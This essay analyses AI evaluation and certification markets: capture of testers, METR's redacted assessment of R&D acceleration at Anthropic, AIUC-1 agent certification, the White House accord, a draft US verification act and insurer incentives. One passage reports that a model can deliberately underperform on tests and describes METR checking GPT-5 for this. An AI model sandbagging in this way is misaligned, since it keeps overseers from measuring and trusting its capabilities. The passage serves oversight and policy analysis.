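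The paper proves that a developer has more reason to seek influence when a high score is worth more and when *λ* is larger. This follows almost directly from the equation. If *λ* is zero, the developer's effort to gain influence achieves nothing, and the paper has no data on the size of *λ* for any real testing body. Its wage figures show that good questions are expensive, which may explain why testers need money but does not show that the money changes the tests. FrontierMath and Arena's paid evaluations show that developers have opportunities to influence testers, but not how often they succeed.

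Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulate a whole market in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*. Six developers decide how to spend their budgets over 40 monthly rounds, while funders, a regulator and many kinds of consumer respond to test scores. In one version, the decisions follow simple rules, and in another, language models play the developers, funders and regulator.

Dave and colleagues simulate capture by turning the testing body into a company that charges for each entry. In the runs with language models, a developer can enter up to ten versions a month and keep the best score. Paying developers also get early information about what each new test will reward.

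In the only two runs with language models, the gap between published scores and consumer satisfaction widened by 0.011 and 0.008. Market concentration fell in both. In 30 runs with simple rules, it rose slightly on average, but chance could easily explain the rise. Dave and colleagues acknowledge that neither effect on concentration is established.

The wider gap almost follows from the assumptions, because letting developers keep the best of ten noisy scores will raise published scores in any simulation. Dave and colleagues also set the value of early information high enough for its effects to stand out from random variation. They removed the usual delay in reporting scores, which gave the extra entries their largest possible effect.

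The testing body in this simulation also never decides to favour a paying customer. It sells the same services to anyone who can afford them and marks every entry by the same rules. Dave and colleagues leave out rival testers and the testing body's own reputation, the two forces that determined whether a rater stayed honest in the models of credit rating agencies. The simulation is useful for finding questions to investigate, but it provides almost no evidence about how likely capture is. The audits in Gujarat and the bond ratings from before and after S&P changed who paid are much better evidence, even though they come from other industries.

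### When a developer wants to look weak

A developer may exaggerate its model's capabilities to customers, but it may also want a regulator to believe that the same model is too weak to be dangerous.

Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons studied this kind of problem in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989). Suppose a model is either strong or weak at finding flaws in software, and only the developer knows which. If customers believe it is strong, the developer earns an extra $10 million if they are right but only $4 million if they are wrong, because disappointed customers leave. If regulators believe it is strong, they impose restrictions that cost the developer $6 million whether or not they are right.

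If the developer speaks to customers and regulators privately, it will tell customers that the model is strong and regulators that it is weak, whatever the truth, so neither learns anything. A single public statement to both can be more informative. The developer of a strong model gains $4 million overall by admitting its strength, while the developer of a weak one would lose $2 million by claiming to be strong. Both therefore tell the truth, because a lie that helps them with one audience would hurt them more with the other.

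Developers' public claims depend on how much restrictions would cost them. Above $10 million, every developer will claim that its model is weak, and below $4 million, every developer will claim that it is strong. Stricter rules for dangerous models can therefore make developers' own statements less informative, which increases the need for outside tests. Farrell and Gibbons also show that adding a second audience can prevent honest communication with the first. A developer might tell a security company frankly what its model can do, but stay vague if a regulator were also listening.

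Developers can partly avoid this constraint by publishing different measures for different readers, such as coding scores in a product announcement and a cautious assessment in a risk report. Testing only partly solves the problem, because a model can deliberately underperform.

METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR, a Californian non-profit that tests advanced models, checked whether OpenAI's GPT-5 was deliberately underperforming. METR used AI to review the model's written reasoning and concluded that this was unlikely. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions also made METR more confident in its measurements, so its conclusion rested partly on information from the company whose model it was testing.

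### METR inside Anthropic

In autumn 2026, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the work from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about 15 interviews and studied Anthropic's internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

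According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but it gave METR more access than METR had expected, including test scores for unreleased models. METR did not ask to try those models itself, so it examined Anthropic's records rather than repeating the company's tests.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Part of the evidence was an index combining many test scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

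Readers can see only some of the evidence behind METR's conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to remove any information that was not already public, and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

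Redactions on this scale are not inevitable. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR wrote that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted otherwise. The subject probably explains part of the difference. Evidence about what makes research faster is valuable to competitors, and it becomes more valuable as the speedup grows. A large acceleration may therefore be harder to document in public than a small one.

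### A factor of almost two

METR also reviewed Anthropic's public statements. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version that METR read was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

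The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to two and how uncertain it was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

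METR's figures do not establish that the August statement was wrong. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the overall pace had doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the earlier rate, and the difference between 1.8 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty. METR was also describing October, and the pace could have increased since August.

The August wording may simply reflect the habit of reporting which side of a threshold an estimate falls on, rather than an attempt by the developer to look weak to regulators. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly warned that AI was increasingly building its successors and called on the industry to slow down, which a company would be unlikely to do if it only wanted to hide the acceleration.

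Anthropic did not dispute METR's main findings. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees its safety policy, wrote in a post, which Brinsa quotes from the Associated Press, that many of the findings matched his own views. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models.

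### Independence that depends on access

METR needs Anthropic to give it access, though not money. A company that disliked METR's conclusions could refuse the next assessment, much as a bond issuer could switch to another rating agency. METR would lose influence and information rather than fees.

Some evidence suggests that this has not made METR timid. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's previous risk report, which found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, METR thought a staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the level of risk. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR extensive access for the autumn assessment, and METR criticised Anthropic again.

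This is a good sign about both organisations, but it covers only one relationship over less than a year. Companies that expect bad reviews may never invite an assessor, so the published reviews may come mainly from companies with less to hide. Outsiders also cannot see which requests Anthropic refused. Access can influence an assessor indirectly, for example if its staff come to share the assumptions of the people they interview every day.

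Without METR's right to report redactions, readers would face the problem Dye described, because they could not tell a complete report from one that had lost its best evidence. Even with that right, readers cannot check the conclusion, and METR acknowledged that they had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Even with its redactions, the assessment led many readers to expect powerful AI sooner, according to Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary on it, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If a redacted assessment can change so many minds, a less scrupulous assessor could use one to do a lot of harm.

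A second assessor could check the conclusion without making trade secrets public. Anthropic could show it the unredacted evidence under the same confidentiality rules, and the assessor could publish whether it agreed. For the check to be independent, someone other than Anthropic would have to choose the assessor.

### Government tests and secrecy

A government can choose the assessor and require access by law, but testing in the United States has relied largely on agreements with developers. The main federal body for this work is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Its agreements of May 2026 are among the latest. The White House also has an unpublished framework for testing models.

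Testing bodies have good reasons to keep parts of their programmes secret. Test questions lose their value once developers can train on them, and a test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon might itself contain dangerous information. Developers may also show more to a tester that will not pass their secrets to competitors.

None of these reasons applies to everything in a testing programme. Esposito and Zhang distinguish between revealing a test's questions and revealing its procedures, such as who runs it, how they choose the questions and when they retire old ones. In their model, publishing procedures makes a test more reliable because it makes the tester more accountable. They assume this effect rather than measure it, but the distinction is sensible. A government could publish the pass mark, the version it tested, the access it had and the developer's right to object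 to publication without revealing any questions.

If the standard for passing a test is secret, a company that passes can advertise the fact, but nobody else can tell how demanding the test was. A government may also be lenient because it wants domestic companies to stay ahead of foreign ones or plans to use the model itself. If it keeps both the standard and the results secret, outsiders are unlikely to notice.

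Secret questions can also measure the wrong thing. In Dave and colleagues' main simulation, moving from public to secret questions narrowed the gap between scores and consumers' satisfaction on ten of thirteen tests but widened it on the other three. One of the three was a medical test whose secret questions were weighted more toward general reasoning and less toward medical knowledge. The researchers chose those weights, so the result shows only that this could happen. A testing body could check for the problem by having independent specialists compare its secret questions with the work the test is supposed to represent.

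Even an excellent government test would be of little help to the planner with a contract to summarise. CAISI concentrates on risks to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and a model that poses neither risk can still misstate which party indemnifies the other. A provider could still write "government-tested model" on its agent card, and buyers might read too much into those words, as visitors once did with the word "trust" on TRUSTe's seal.

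## Certificates now offered for AI agents

Providers can already buy a certificate for a finished agent instead of relying on tests of the model inside it. One such certificate is for AIUC-1, a private standard launched in 2025 by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed start-up. No law requires it, but companies use it in their marketing, often claiming to be the first of their kind to earn it. Fieldguide (2026) announced that it had the first certified AI platform for audit and advisory work. KPMG (2026) announced that it was the first of the four largest accounting firms to earn the certificate. BlackLine said it had the first certified platform for financial operations (Bramwell, 2026).

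### What AIUC-1 certifies

The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. It has 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls, according to Cabahu's *axigetik*, a reseller's listing. A control is a safeguard such as a filter, an activity log or a written policy. Because half the controls are optional, two certified agents can have different safeguards.

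According to Schellman, the first audit firm AIUC accredited, AIUC tests the agent itself with thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents. Some are prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent will read. An auditor also examines the provider's code, settings and logs, according to Sensiba, another audit firm. KPMG's certified product, aIQ Capture, went through more than 900 technical tests, including tests for invented facts and unsafe content.

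AIUC-1 mainly certifies security, safety and business controls, and does not certify capability. Fieldguide's chief technology officer said it certifies the agents' traceability, human oversight and guardrails.

The word "reliability" could mislead buyers. arc42's *AIUC-1* defines it as behaving predictably and consistently and handling errors properly. An agent can be predictable and consistent but still wrong, for example if it misreads every long indemnification clause in the same way.

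Tests of whether a product invents facts come closest to measuring capability, but they may have little to do with a buyer's work. Even if 90 of KPMG's 900 tests checked for this and the product passed them all, it could still fail about 3% of the time. That figure would apply only to situations like those in the tests.

### One company with four jobs

AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance that providers can buy once certified. The provider chooses an auditor from those AIUC has accredited, and the auditor collects evidence and writes the report. No outside body accredits AIUC. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* compares the arrangement with credit ratings that issuers pay for, and cites Zack Korman's argument that it creates conflicts of interest at every step.

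AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the provider also decides which product to submit for certification, and with which tools and data. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which model versions and tools the audit covered, because a report on "the agent" may not describe what they will use.

Certification usually takes four to eight weeks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. AIUC first looks for gaps in the provider's safeguards, then helps fix them, and then runs the tests. This probably makes agents safer, but it means AIUC tests safeguards it helped design and may be reluctant to fail them.

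Auditors review the controls once a year, and AIUC repeats the technical tests at least once a quarter. Zeltser points out that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so buyers have to ask for the latest quarterly results. If an agent's scaffold were updated twice a day, it would go through about 180 releases between quarterly tests.

Some of the information is public. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* (2025), which covers a company that sells AI sales coaching, explains that AIUC-1 applies to a specific system or product. A buyer who finds no entry for an agent cannot tell whether the agent failed or its provider never applied. According to Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast with guests from AIUC and Schellman, the full report is about 100 pages long, and providers can show it to customers instead of answering their questionnaires.

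### The accountants join in

In October 2026, AIUC and the AICPA announced a joint offering that combines AIUC-1 with a SOC 2 examination. They called it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). That description fits the offering well, since the review covers business risk and not whether an agent's answers are correct.

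The AICPA brings established standards and a system of peer review, although the dispute over Delve showed that a slow review could miss a lot. Peer review does not cover AIUC, so if AIUC continues to run the technical tests, those tests will still have no outside check.

The offering also gives accountants a new service to sell. Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance* describes a joint report that called accountants ideally positioned to meet this demand. They may be well suited to reviewing records and procedures, but they have no special skill in judging whether an agent understands a lease.

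### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models:

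1. Internal controls monitor the models' abilities and behaviour.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses them too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so the firms being assessed will help define good practice.

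The accord does not define independence or say who is qualified to do the outside assessment. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. One could give METR wide access for three months, and the other could pay a friendly consultant to check a short list of policies.

Desai, who runs Schellman, also warns that an evaluator that helped design the controls it reviews may not be objective. This is a sensible test, and AIUC-1 has trouble passing it. Schellman itself tells customers that AIUC will help them fix gaps, including technical ones, before AIUC tests the result.

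Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Such a board could set rules for assessors, but it might have conflicts of interest too. The same article reports that AI executives and investors were among the largest individual donors in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump.

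### Licensed verifiers

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) is a more detailed plan. It is a discussion draft from two members of the House of Representatives, dated 2 June, and has no legal force. It would require large AI developers to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" (IVO) every six months. The requirement would apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

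The director of CAISI, the federal testing centre, would license the IVOs. Each applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry, disclose its funding and submit a plan describing its tests and methods. The director would have to revoke an IVO's licence if it lost its independence, departed materially from its plan or verified models that turned out to lack acceptable safeguards.

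Several parts of the draft address problems that earlier certifiers had. IVOs would get unredacted records, and their reports would have to describe any important limit on their access. If a change to a model made an earlier finding invalid, the IVO would have seven days to report it. The director could order a second audit to reproduce the first one's findings. This resembles the repeat readings in Gujarat, except that the developer would arrange the second audit and the draft does not require a different IVO.

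Other parts leave room for capture. The developer would still choose its IVO, and because each IVO would write its own plan, some approved plans would probably be easier to satisfy than others. The standard is also vague. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the likelihood and size of each. Honest assessors could easily disagree about that, so developers would gain from seeking out a favourable one.

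Developers could be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO, denying it access, misreporting its findings or breaking their own published safety framework, but not for a critical report alone. If the IVO thought the framework was inadequate, it would recommend changes, although the director could write rules that made some corrections compulsory. The audit reports would go to the director and to any state attorneys general who asked for them, but would be exempt from freedom of information requests.

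States have also begun to pass laws on outside assessment, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026). The federal draft would block state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop models, but not laws about models already in use, so a state scheme for certifying agents on sale could probably continue. The provisions on independent verification organizations (IVOs) and state laws would both expire after three years, when each developer would have had only four or five rounds of audits.

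### Britain's roadmap

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) sets out Britain's plan to build an industry of assessors. It is a policy paper from the Starmer government, which left office in 2026, and it places no legal duty on AI companies. It counts more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, worth about £1.01 billion in 2024, and suggests the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fall. That would require growth of about 30% a year.

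The paper says outside assessors check AI systems independently, but also provide tailored services to firms that lack the skills in-house. A consultant who helps a client improve its agent has different loyalties from an auditor who tells the public whether the agent works. A government that wants the market to grow quickly may be reluctant to insist on keeping the two roles separate.

### The same questions for each scheme

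| | AIUC-1 | White House accord | Draft federal act | Britain's roadmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Private and voluntary | Voluntary, with no new legal duties | Discussion draft, with no legal force | Policy paper, with no legal force |
| Who chooses the assessor? | The provider chooses the auditor, but AIUC runs the tests | The AI company | The developer, from a list of licensed IVOs | The company that wants an assessment |
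| Who pays? | The provider | Left open | The developer | The company that wants an assessment |
| Who checks the assessor? | AIUC accredits auditors, but nobody outside accredits AIUC | Left open | The director of CAISI | No compulsory check |
| What happens after a bad result? | The provider fixes the gaps, often with AIUC's help | The company fixes the problem, and a board committee oversees it | The IVO reports confidentially and recommends corrections | The company and its assessor decide |
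| Who bears the loss if a certified system fails? | Insurers for insured losses, otherwise the provider or its customers | Whoever is liable under existing law | The developer or the victims, and almost never the IVO | Whoever is liable under existing law |

None of these schemes assigns assessors at random or pays them from a central fund, as the Gujarat trial did. The federal draft has the strongest check on assessors, but it covers only a few large developers and only catastrophic risks, defined as risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in damage. It would not cover an agent that misread contracts, even on a large scale, unless the losses exceeded $1 billion and came from something like a cyberattack or a loss of control.

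### What supporters expect

The main argument for a shared certificate is that it saves buyers from each asking the same questions. According to the Zeno.FM podcast, the AIUC-1 report replaces about 70% of the usual exchange of questionnaires. Suppose each corporate customer's review costs $2,000, so that the report saves $1,400 per customer. If certification costs $40,000 a year, a provider would need 29 such customers to recover the cost, since five would save only $7,000.

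The 70% figure comes from people who sell the certificate, but the argument is sound even if the true figure is lower. The argument also explains why critics worry about small firms. Desai accepts that an expensive process could exclude small firms and wants expectations to match the risks. But a provider's size is a poor guide to those risks, since a tiny company's agent may have access to a bank's payment system.

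Supporters also claim that AIUC-1 can't become a paperwork exercise, because an agent either withstands the attacks or doesn't. This testing is its main advantage over SOC 2, and even Zeltser considers the report useful evidence that somebody tested the agent's controls. But Zeltser notes that some safety and society requirements call for judgement and can be satisfied with documents alone. A lenient auditor could do the most harm in those areas.

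### What critics fear

In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an advocacy group, warns that outside assessment can miss the most consequential risks, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. CDT accepts that outsiders can reduce conflicts of interest and bring more varied expertise, but stresses how hard it is to build tests that measure what assessors want to measure.

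CDT illustrates the first problem with New York's hiring law, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. AIUC-1 has a similar weakness if providers submit their safest product and advertise the certificate under the company's name. A simple remedy would be to show the product and version on the badge, so that people couldn't easily mistake it for a judgement on the whole company.

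The second problem is that the people an agent harms are often not its customers. A company that buys a certified recruiting agent will want to know whether the agent leaks data. A rejected applicant cares more about whether the agent read the application correctly, but has no say in which agent the company chooses and is unlikely to see the certification report.

The federal draft shows how the third problem could arise. After a catastrophe, people could successfully sue the IVO that had approved the model only if they had clear and convincing evidence that its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. The IVO would owe nothing if it was merely careless, or if its deliberate misconduct damaged only property. Under a similar rule, TÜV Rheinland would probably not have had to compensate the women with PIP implants, because the courts found it careless.

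There is a reasonable case for some protection. A firm that earns a few million dollars a year from audits could not survive a billion-dollar judgment, so few firms might apply for a licence without protection. But limiting damages to, say, five years of audit fees would solve that problem and still make carelessness expensive. The draft relies instead on the threat of losing a licence, which would matter less to an IVO that planned to leave the business or expected the law to lapse.

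The draft's immunity covers only the IVO, so a developer could not use it to escape a lawsuit. Developers might still cite a favourable audit as evidence that they had been careful. A court should give that evidence little weight if the developer chose a lenient IVO and kept the report secret.

Many of the people in this debate have something to sell. Desai discloses that Schellman provides the kind of assurance the article discusses. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, which promises "credible, independent evidence", advertises BSI's own audits. These interests don't make them wrong, and Desai's proposals to disclose conflicts and publish the limits of each assessment would help buyers. But people who sell assurance have less reason to ask whether a buyer would be better off spending the money on a short trial with its own documents.

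### Whether an insurer makes a better certifier

AIUC's founders respond to concerns about a conflict of interest by saying that they also sell insurance and would lose money if certified agents caused losses. Underwriters Laboratories began with similar motives, but its backers insured property that a faulty product might burn down. AIUC insures the agents it certifies, so an applicant for a certificate is also a potential insurance customer.

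Suppose a certificate costs $25,000 and a year's insurance for up to $1 million costs $20,000. A well-protected agent has a 1% chance of causing a $1 million claim, and a poorly protected one has a 5% chance. A certifier that sells no insurance gains $25,000 by passing the poorly protected agent. A certifier that also insures the agent takes in $45,000 but would pay an average of $50,000 in claims, so it does better to refuse.

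This motive weakens quickly as the certifier shares more of the risk with other insurers. AIUC's insurance goes through Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where many insurers share risks. If other insurers took 80% of the premiums and claims in this example, the certifier would gain $19,000 by passing the poorly protected agent. But sharing the risk with stronger insurers protects policyholders, because a small start-up might be unable to pay if a flaw in one popular model caused a hundred claims at once.

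The certificate and the insurance are also separate purchases. If only one in four certified providers bought insurance and the certifier carried all the risk, the certifier would gain an average of $17,500 by passing a poorly protected agent. The true gain might be smaller, since providers who know their agents are risky have the most reason to buy insurance.

An insurer can also accept a bad risk and charge more for it. If the premium for the poorly protected agent were $60,000, the certifier would expect to earn $35,000 from it, as much as from the well-protected one, and would have no reason to refuse either agent a certificate. Buyers would learn more from the premiums than from the certificates, so a directory could ask providers to publish what they pay for each $1 million of insurance. Premiums also depend on the type of work and the policy terms, so buyers could fairly compare them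 only between agents that are similar in both.

Finally, an insurer cares about losses that lead to claims. A data leak or an unauthorised payment can produce a large claim, so AIUC has good reason to test for them. A wrong contract summary that cost 92 cents probably won't lead to a claim, especially if nobody notices the mistake. An insurer could therefore profit from insuring an agent that was secure but wrong 45% of the time. It would have a reason to care about accuracy if the policy paid buyers for ordinary wrong answers, but somebody would still have to find those answers.
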